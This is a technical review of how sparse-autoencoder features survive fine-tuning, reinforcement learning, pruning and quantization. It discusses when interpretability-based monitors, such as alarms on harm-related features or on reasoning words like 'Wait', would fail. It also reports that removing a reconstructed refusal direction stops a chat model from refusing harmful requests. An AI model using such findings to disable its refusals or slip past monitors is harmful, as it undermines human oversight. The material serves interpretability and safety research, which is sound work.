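$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

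The vector $z$ has one entry for each feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the two $b$ terms are fixed offsets. Training looks for the values that make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ as small as possible. Older SAEs set no limit on the number of active features and discourage activity with a penalty instead:

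$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_j z_j$$

This is an L1 penalty, and the number $\alpha$ sets how strict it is.

A dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions, but it can use only a few at a time. Without this limit, it could rebuild any activation perfectly from meaningless directions. With it, training favours directions that match recurring patterns in the data. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts on which it is most active, usually by giving them to a language model. The label therefore describes when the feature is active in a particular model.

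*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

The usual measure of how well a dictionary fits is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and the sums run over many tokens. If the average squared distance from activations to their mean is 50, and the average squared distance to their reconstructions is 10, the FVU is 0.2. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 1, and a worse one would score above 1. Some researchers instead report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU and is negative when the FVU is above 1.

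The FVU treats all errors alike, whether or not the model uses the missing part. A second test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary

In 2024, Kissane and others trained dictionaries on a middle layer of several base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. On Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, the base model's dictionary did nearly as well in the splicing test as one trained on the chat model. They took this as a sign that the base and chat models had very similar activations.

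There were two exceptions. The transferred dictionaries were bad at reconstructing extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the very start of a text. Training the dictionaries on another 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million used to train from scratch. The second exception was the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, on which transfer failed altogether.

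*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, extends the test to two models fine-tuned for specialised tasks, a Gemma 2B model on Python code and a Mistral 7B model on mathematics problems. The table gives the results for one layer of each. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Measure | Gemma 2B and its Python version | Mistral 7B and its mathematics version |
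|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, before and after | 0.97, then −10.27 | 0.68, then 0.58 |
| Extra prediction loss from splicing, before and after | 0.51, then 4.21 | 0.15, then 0.16 |
| Average number of active features, before and after | 54, then 85 | 83, then 90 |
| Cosine similarity of the two models' activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity across the two models | 0.39 | 0.96 |

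A variance explained of −10.27 means that the dictionary's squared error was about 11 times the variance of the activations. The experimenters had already discarded the extremely large activations. They also tested the dictionary on the kind of text it was trained on, so unfamiliar code was not the cause.

Their explanation follows Kissane and others, who found that the weights of Gemma 2B's base and chat versions are unusually far apart. The Python model was made from the chat version, so it had gone through two rounds of fine-tuning, and the first alone was enough to make the dictionary fail. On this account, the dictionary failed because the weights had moved so far, and programming had little to do with it. The cosine similarity between the weights takes minutes to compute and correctly indicated the failure here, but two models are too few to establish a threshold.

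The failure was also only partial. The activity of about 10% of the sampled features still correlated above 0.8 between the two Gemma models, though the experimenters caution that this may be noise. They also did not train a new dictionary on the Python model, which may well have sparse features that the old dictionary missed.

### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two pairs each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each base model's depth, on 2 billion tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once.

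Galichin and colleagues changed the text and the model separately. Keeping the base model but switching from web text to real chatbot conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Running those conversations through the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar text, and a researcher who tested only the chat model on chat data would have wrongly attributed all of it to fine-tuning. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. The base-model dictionaries did about 9% worse on the chat models than dictionaries trained directly on those models, even though the chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much text.

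If the two models' activations were nearly identical, this would need no further explanation. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both models and picked out the tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. These made up between 13 and 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. For each of them, they compared the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models:

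$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the base dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary must capture part of what fine-tuning changed.

They then compared which features were active in the two models:

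$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose a dictionary allows four active features per token, and the token is the last word of "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" In the base model the active features are "household", "chemistry", "question" and "list". In the chat model they are "chemistry", "question", "warning" and "medical advice". Two features are active in both models and six in at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each model's active features are also active in the other.

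On the divergent tokens, the measured overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared about 18 to 67 features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the old directions remain useful for describing the chat model but become active on different occasions.

Drift probably isn't the full explanation, even on these tokens. With an explained ratio of 0.7, the dictionary's error is still 70% as large as the entire difference between the models, so much of that difference could consist of changes that the old directions can't represent. The overlap is also sensitive to small disturbances, because only the 100 strongest features count as active. It is hard to say how much of the turnover is meaningful without knowing how far random noise of the same size would lower the overlap.

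Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found an even wider gap between activations and features. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and calls to software tools. The first three used 2,000 examples each, and the last used only 50. In every copy, the activations at each of three layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those of the starting model.

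The lists of feature strengths changed much more. With the largest dictionary (262,144 features), their cosine similarity in the inference variant fell to 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22 of 26. In the mathematics and refusal variants, it was about 0.71 at layer 22.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which is enough to switch many weak features on or off. Activations in one layer also tend to share a large common component, which keeps the cosine high even when the rest changes. A high activation cosine is therefore good evidence that an old dictionary will still reconstruct the activations, but not that the same features will be active. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of a little more fine-tuning, not the difference between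 a base model and a chat model.

Chopra also concludes that training a model to refuse harmful requests changes earlier layers more than the other tasks do, because 30 features flipped between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. That conclusion is doubtful because the method determines these counts. It lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change it flags, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

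### Refusal and the old labels

Base models rarely refuse harmful requests and chat models often do, so refusal is useful for studying what fine-tuning adds. Arditi and others found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues tried to reconstruct this direction for Gemma 2 2B from features in the base model's dictionary.

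They gave harmful and harmless instructions to both models. For each model, they ranked the features by how much more active each was on the harmful instructions, and kept the top 64. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined the directions of the features on each list to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The cosine similarity was 0.51 for the chat model's list and 0.34 for the base model's.

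The difference was much larger when they used the rebuilt directions to control the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the real refusal direction did. Removing the one built from the base model's list left about 70% of responses safe. On harmless requests, adding the direction from the chat model's list caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the one from the base model's list.

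All 128 entries on the two lists come from a dictionary trained only on the base model. So the base model's directions can express much of what controls refusal, but checking which of them respond to harmful text in the base model would not have shown which ones control it. Suppose a safety team had labelled the dictionary on the base model and set an alarm on the 64 features most associated with harm. After chat training, the alarm would miss 59 of the 64 features that now respond most to harmful requests. Some of those 59 might have labels unrelated to harm, since labels describe when a feature was active in the base model.

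The team can't safely reuse the old labels for the chat model, but fixing this takes fairly little work. It can keep the dictionary, run the chat model on new text, and label the features again.

The contrast between the models may be somewhat overstated, because some of the 59 differences could reflect the position at which each model's activations were recorded. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the last of the special tokens that mark the start of its reply. Base models have no such tokens, so the team recorded their activations at a line break after the instruction. A cosine similarity of 0.51 also leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for, so new directions could also contribute to it.

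Other behaviours seem to follow the same pattern. For example, backtracking in distilled reasoning models uses a direction that base models already have.

### Whether fine-tuning creates new features

Several researchers have looked for features that exist only after fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott (2025), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, studied which features emerge, disappear and persist when a one-layer model trained on simple English and Python is fine-tuned on children's stories or on Lua, another programming language.

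Training one dictionary on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version is an unreliable way to find new features, because dictionaries differ even when the model doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Most of a dictionary trained after fine-tuning could therefore look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

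A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the base and chat activations for the same text and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each feature, but gives the feature two directions, one for each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

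If a feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink the length of its base-model direction to zero. Researchers can then compare the lengths of the feature's two directions and call it "chat-only" when the base-model length is close to zero. Researchers who trained early crosscoders this way found what looked like a clean set of chat-only features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features were artefacts. Early crosscoders used an L1 penalty that charges each feature for its strength times the combined length of its two directions:

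$$f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The penalty can mislead in two ways. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. If the concept contributes 0.1 to the base activation, representing it there reduces the squared error by at most 0.01. With a penalty weight of 0.3, representing it fully adds 0.03 to the loss, so training sets the base direction to zero. The concept then looks new, although it remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

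In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into two features. A shared feature with strength 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 3 and one direction of length 1, have a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and the split version includes a feature that looks unique to the chat model.

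Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on a middle layer of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models. It produced 3,176 chat-only features. To check how many were actually specific to the chat model, they measured how much of each feature they could find in the base model's reconstruction and in its reconstruction error. Most turned up in one or the other, so they were not specific to the chat model.

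They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per batch of text. Shrinking a direction no longer avoids a penalty, and splitting a concept in two takes up two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the same test. They activate, for example, when a user states something false, asks about the model's experiences, or requests harmful instructions. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's.

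These features also affect what the model does. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the strongest signs of being chat-only and split them into a more and a less chat-specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half reduced the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own by 50% over the first nine response tokens they measured, compared with 6% for the other half.

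So something specific to the chat model survives the correction, but it may not consist of new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has shifted, because it compares the models on the same text. For example, an old direction for legal warnings might become active on bomb-making questions only after chat training. The crosscoder may well classify it as a chat-only feature, since it is active on those questions in only one model, while a dictionary trained on the base model would show that the direction already existed.

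Both groups found that chat training changes which internal signals accompany a harmful request. They disagree at most about whether the directions are new, and neither experiment settles that. One test would be to look for the chat-only directions from a BatchTopK crosscoder in the base model's activations on a wide range of other text.

### Changes under reinforcement learning

Chat models have usually had some RL as well as fine-tuning, but fewer studies have tested outcome-based RL on its own. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in a required format. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps and trained one dictionary on activations pooled from all of them, so that each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint.

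Most of the change was in about ten of the 12,288 features. It built up gradually, and the largest change was more than four times as big at layer 27 of 28 as at layer 6. The overlap between the active features and those of the starting model fell from 1 to 0.716. This is well above the figures for chat tuning, though Galichin and colleagues had chosen tokens where the models diverged. Unexplained variance rose only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.539.

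The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Those that weakened respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the starting model, the share of answers that were correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 19%, slightly above the 17.5% that RL had achieved. Most of this gain came from formatting. When format is ignored, the starting model already got 27.5% of answers right, compared with 30.8% for the RL model.

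Removing a set of arithmetic features from the RL model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, so the model was using them. But forcing the same features to be active in the starting model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. Their activity faded as the starting model wrote out a solution, and it persisted in the RL model. The features were already available in the starting model, and RL seems to have changed how long they stayed in use.

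In an informal experiment on an even smaller Qwen model, RL on synthetic arithmetic changed the weights by only about 0.03% but the last layer's activations by up to 25%. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights changed the deep activations about 100 times less, so the direction of the weight update mattered. In the early and middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40 to 50% of the activation change, and five directions for 60 to 77%.

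The weight updates themselves can be similarly concentrated. Any update matrix $\Delta W$ can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each part responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and writes to one direction in the output, $u_i$. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the base model reasons about as well as the fully trained one if researchers add only the largest part, scaled up to the size of the whole update. The weight and activation measurements agree here, although a low-rank weight update doesn't guarantee a low-rank change in the activations, because later layers can spread a change in one direction across many.

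Fine-tuning without RL can also concentrate activation changes along one direction. In three of Chopra's four fine-tuned variants, one direction accounted for 68–79% of the variation in how activations changed at layer 7 and 17–33% at layer 22. In the fourth, the refusal variant, the shares were 89% at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22.

These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to keep using a dictionary through RL, since a few changed directions are easier to inspect than thousands. But the models are tiny and the runs were short by commercial standards. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 40.8%, so longer training improves more than the format of the answers. Their dictionary was also trained on every checkpoint, so it allows consistent comparisons between checkpoints but doesn't test whether a dictionary made before RL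 would still work. It left half the variance unexplained even at the start, and they measured the drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

### Dictionaries for random networks

So far we have assumed that a dictionary with sparse, easily labelled features is evidence of what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training SAEs on the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. They kept the trained token vectors in some versions and randomised them in others.

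To score the features, Heap and colleagues used a large Llama model to write an explanation of each one from examples, then to judge whether marked tokens in other texts matched the feature. On the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and the reconstruction scores were often similar too. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models.

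The most likely reason is that text is itself sparse, and multiplying the token vectors by random matrices mostly preserves that sparsity. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

The trained and random networks did have different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature's activity was spread over many tokens or concentrated on one or two. In trained models, it became more spread out in higher layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, features remained tied to particular tokens at every depth. For example, a random network might have a feature for the word "bank", but we would not expect it to have one for financial fraud in general.

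If a dictionary can find features that a language model can label even when the weights are random, it is less impressive that such features survive fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights. Sparsity in this weak sense seems to come from the text and the architecture, and doesn't need pretraining. The abstract features are the ones worth having, and they do depend on training. A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or a high labelling score after fine-tuning would not show whether they had survived.

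Interventions provide better evidence than scores for reconstruction or labelling, which cannot show whether a model uses a direction. Galichin and colleagues removed a direction built from old features and the chat model stopped refusing, which showed that the model was using something in those directions. Heap and colleagues' measure of token spread would also be easy to apply before and after fine-tuning.

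## Features after the weights are rounded to fewer bits

Researchers mostly study models at full precision (usually 16 bits per weight), but many people run quantized copies to save memory. Anyone who monitors such a copy with the original model's dictionary assumes that the features still activate on the same text.

### How rounding works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It handles the weights that feed each output of a layer as one row and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. With $b$ bits, the largest number it can store is $2^{b-1}-1$, so it chooses a step size $s$ that puts the row's largest weight exactly there:

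$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right)$$

For a row with the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.06 and 0.02, the rounding step at 8 bits is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055. At 4 bits it is 0.70/7, or 0.1.

| Original weight | Steps at 8 bits | Value at 8 bits | Steps at 4 bits | Value at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 | 7 | 0.7 |
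| −0.32 | −58 | −0.320 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.06 | 11 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and each bit removed roughly doubles the error. The error hardly matters at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the third weight grows by two thirds and the fourth rounds to zero. The largest weight sets the step, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole row.

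### Survival at each bit-width

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested what this does to features in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and Google's Gemma 2 2B, which is about 30 times larger. For one layer of each model, Duan took a published sparse autoencoder and left it unchanged. It then read the activations of the full-precision model and of each rounded copy on identical text. If feature $j$ has strength $x_t$ at token $t$ in the original and $y_t$ in the copy, its score is the correlation between the two:

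$$c_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, y)}{\text{SD}(x)\,\text{SD}(y)}$$

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two strengths rise and fall together across the text, and SD is the standard deviation. A feature counts as surviving if its score is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Duan included only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma.

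| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46% |

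When the weights are rounded to as few as 6 bits, nearly all the features that fail still tend to be active in the right places, but their strength is less reliable.

The exact survival rates depend a lot on the cutoff. Gemma's median score at 6 bits was 0.903, so a cutoff of 0.9 splits its features almost in half. Duan also tried other cutoffs for Pythia at 6 bits, and survival ranged from 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 to 44% with 0.95.

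The choice of layer matters even more. At 6 bits, 62% of active features survived at layer 4 of Pythia, the layer shown in the table, but 99.95% survived at layer 2. At 5 bits, 94.7% still survived at layer 2. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, but two more layers seem too few to explain such a gap, and one layer's dictionary may be more sensitive than the other's. Duan counts layer 2 as support because survival falls as precision drops there too. But since the 6-bit figure varies this much within one small model, it is hard to predict for any other.

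The experiment also tests only the dictionary trained on the original model. A new dictionary trained on the rounded model might recover a feature if rounding has shifted its direction, but would probably not help if rounding has added noise along that direction.

### Why perplexity can improve while features blur

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, then

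$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Rounding Gemma's weights to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, even though 18.7% of its active features degraded. The improvement appeared in all five random samples of the text that Duan checked, and also under a second procedure that gave the model more context. Under that procedure, the 6-bit copy's perplexity was also 3.5% better than the original's, although barely half of its features survived. A developer judging by perplexity alone would have preferred both copies to the original.

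This is possible partly because perplexity compares a model's predictions with the text, not with the original model's predictions. Duan found that the output scores differed from the original model's about twice as much at 7 bits as at 8, so the 7-bit model predicted the text better but behaved less like the original. Measuring the KL divergence between the two models' outputs could have revealed this.

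Perplexity is also an average over every token, so damage to rarely used features barely changes it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and losing it cuts the probability of the correct next token there to about a third of its previous value. Perplexity rises by only about 0.1%. Other features may contribute so little to the output that making them less precise has no effect on any token.

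Rounding may not really have improved Gemma, though. Gemma's full-precision perplexity was 459, compared with 68 for the far smaller Pythia, and was still 46 with more context. The two models split text into different tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Gemma was clearly doing badly for some reason unrelated to rounding. A small change to the weights might help a model in that state without helping it in normal use. The Pythia result is less striking but avoids this problem. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its features degraded.

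### Weak features fail first

Duan predicted which features would survive rounding to 6 bits using only four statistics from the full-precision model: how rarely a feature is active, its average strength, its peak strength, and the ratio of peak to average. When one feature that survived was compared with one that did not, the method ranked the surviving feature higher 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. Peak strength was the best single predictor. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

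A simple model of noise explains why. Suppose rounding adds random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ to a feature whose own strength varies with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, the correlation is

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma_n/\sigma_x)^2}}$$

The correlation between a feature's values before and after rounding falls below 0.9 once the noise's standard deviation reaches about 48% of the feature's own, and below 0.5 at about 1.7 times. The same error can therefore obscure a weak feature while leaving a strong one readable. Because each lost bit roughly doubles the error in the weights, a feature can be well above a chosen threshold at one bit-width and below it a bit or two lower.

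If this is right, other kinds of disturbance should harm the same features. Duan tested this with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and pruned about 17% of the weights to bring perplexity close to that of the 6-bit models. The overlap between the two sets of failed features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Unrelated sets of the same sizes would have given about 0.24 and 0.37. Pruning harmed more of Gemma's features than rounding did, and 0.79 is about the highest overlap possible for sets of such different sizes, so nearly every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. The two methods are partly similar, though, because coarse rounding also sets the smallest weights to zero, as it did with the 0.02 in the example.

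### What pruning studies add

Duan builds on *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, in which Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared two ways of pruning three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how large the inputs to each weight usually are. The researchers trained separate dictionaries on the original and pruned models, then matched features across the two dictionaries when their directions were each other's closest and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% of the weights removed from Gemma 2 2B, 79% of features had a match after Wanda and 21% after magnitude pruning.

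Rare features survived much better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features rely on weights that many features share.

Rare features may also have matched more often because of how the dictionaries were trained. Two dictionaries for the same model matched on fewer than 4% of features when their random starting weights differed, so the dictionaries for the original and pruned models could hardly have matched on 50 to 80% unless they had started from the same weights. Training adjusts rare features less often, so they may have stayed closer to that common starting point. Duan's frozen dictionary avoids this problem, and there too the most frequently active features failed more.

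Borobia and colleagues also applied a published dictionary, unchanged, to pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. They conclude that developers can keep their old dictionaries. But pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the dictionary still fit the activations closely even though the model no longer worked. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also found that old dictionaries did nearly as well as new ones on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B after half the weights were pruned.

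Borobia and colleagues conclude that the survival of a feature's direction does not predict its causal importance. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. The two groups had almost the same effect, with averages of 0.695 and 0.696 in Gemma 3, and differed by no more than 1.2% in any model.

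The test may not have been able to detect a difference between the two groups. It removed a feature by replacing the model's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect even with every feature present, and its error probably accounts for most of the divergence in both groups. An average divergence of 0.7 is implausibly large for removing a single feature, especially since many of the features would not have been active at the measured token. A fairer baseline would be the reconstruction with no features removed. Duan's study includes no interventions, so it is still unclear how much the blurred features affect a model's behavior.

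### The methods used in deployment

Duan simulated plain rounding, which is cruder than the methods developers commonly use. GPTQ rounds one layer at a time in a way designed to keep that layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less. Either might preserve more features at 4 bits than plain rounding does. Nobody appears to have measured how well sparse features survive GPTQ, AWQ, or quantization-aware training, which trains a model to tolerate rounding.

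Other instruments provide some evidence. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens on GPTQ versions of Llama 3.1 8B while the model completed statements of fact, such as the capital of a country. Of the 7,777 facts that the original model knew, the 4-bit version got 2,116 wrong. For those, the correct answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but more faintly. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 68% of the lost facts. At 2 bits, the correct answer never emerged at any layer. Restoring full-precision activations partway through the model did not help, because the remaining layers could no longer process them.

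Directions that researchers compute by averaging over many examples also change little when the weights are rounded. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied directions that change a model's tone or the length of its reasoning when added to its activations. They computed each direction separately at every precision, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity to the full-precision direction was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, a 4-bit format with values spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights. Behaviour was less stable. Without any steering, one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 54.5% to 36.5% in NF4.

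In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) fitted interventions that reduce toxic language to full-precision versions of Gemma 2 2B and a small IBM model, then applied them to copies quantized to the 4-bit NF4 format. They worked about as well as interventions fitted to the quantized copies. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that the best refusal direction stayed at the same layer and token position under AWQ and 8-bit quantization, but pruning often moved it.

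These results need not conflict with Duan's. Rounding errors vary between inputs, so they partly cancel when researchers average over many examples. No such averaging occurs when a feature is used to detect one particular token. Rounding is therefore less of a problem for a team that steers a quantized model with an averaged direction than for one that relies on a single feature to trigger warnings.

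Coarser measurements show little change. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, report that the number of neurons that are almost never active stays about the same when the weights are rounded to 8 or 4 bits. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) used simple classifiers to predict from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was true. In both the original model and a 4-bit AWQ version, the classifiers' accuracy was nearly the same whether the prompt encouraged honesty or deception.

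Blurred features might cause more trouble when a model has to use several together. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models can still write rare words that they can no longer define. One explanation it offers is that a model can produce a word from a single blurred feature but needs many features at once to define it. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not examine the models' internals.

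### Reasoning text from quantized models

Heavy rounding can also change how a model reasons in writing. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with their quantized versions. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits changed little in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Rounding them to 3 bits with AWQ reduced that model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased its average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 52% of its errors, the 3-bit model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at full precision. Larger models were affected less.

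Lotfi and colleagues looked for where the two versions diverged by giving them the same partial solutions and comparing their predictions for the next token. The largest differences involved words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the smallest involved mathematical symbols. Hesitation words tend to come where the original model is already unsure how to continue, so a small error can change which word is chosen. When the researchers made 50 such words less likely, reasoning became 12 to 23% shorter on average, usually with no loss of accuracy.

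A heavily quantized model often writes "Wait" when nothing is wrong, so it could mislead a monitor that treats the word as a sign that the model has noticed a problem. This seems less of a concern with milder rounding. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), which tested many of the same models, found no increase in output length.

The closest evidence on faithfulness comes from ordinary chat models. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 4 and 8 bits with GPTQ, AWQ and another common method. They planted hints that biased the models towards particular answers and counted a step-by-step explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect the bias. On average, quantization lowered the share of faithful explanations by 3.4%.

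One result was far worse than the average. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share on a test of logical inference fell from 90% to 41.8% with 4-bit GPTQ, but stayed above 90% with the other two 4-bit methods. That particular quantized copy may be faulty. Yet it scored better than the original on a second measure, which checks whether the same parts of the input influence the answer and the explanation. A developer who used only that measure would have missed the problem.

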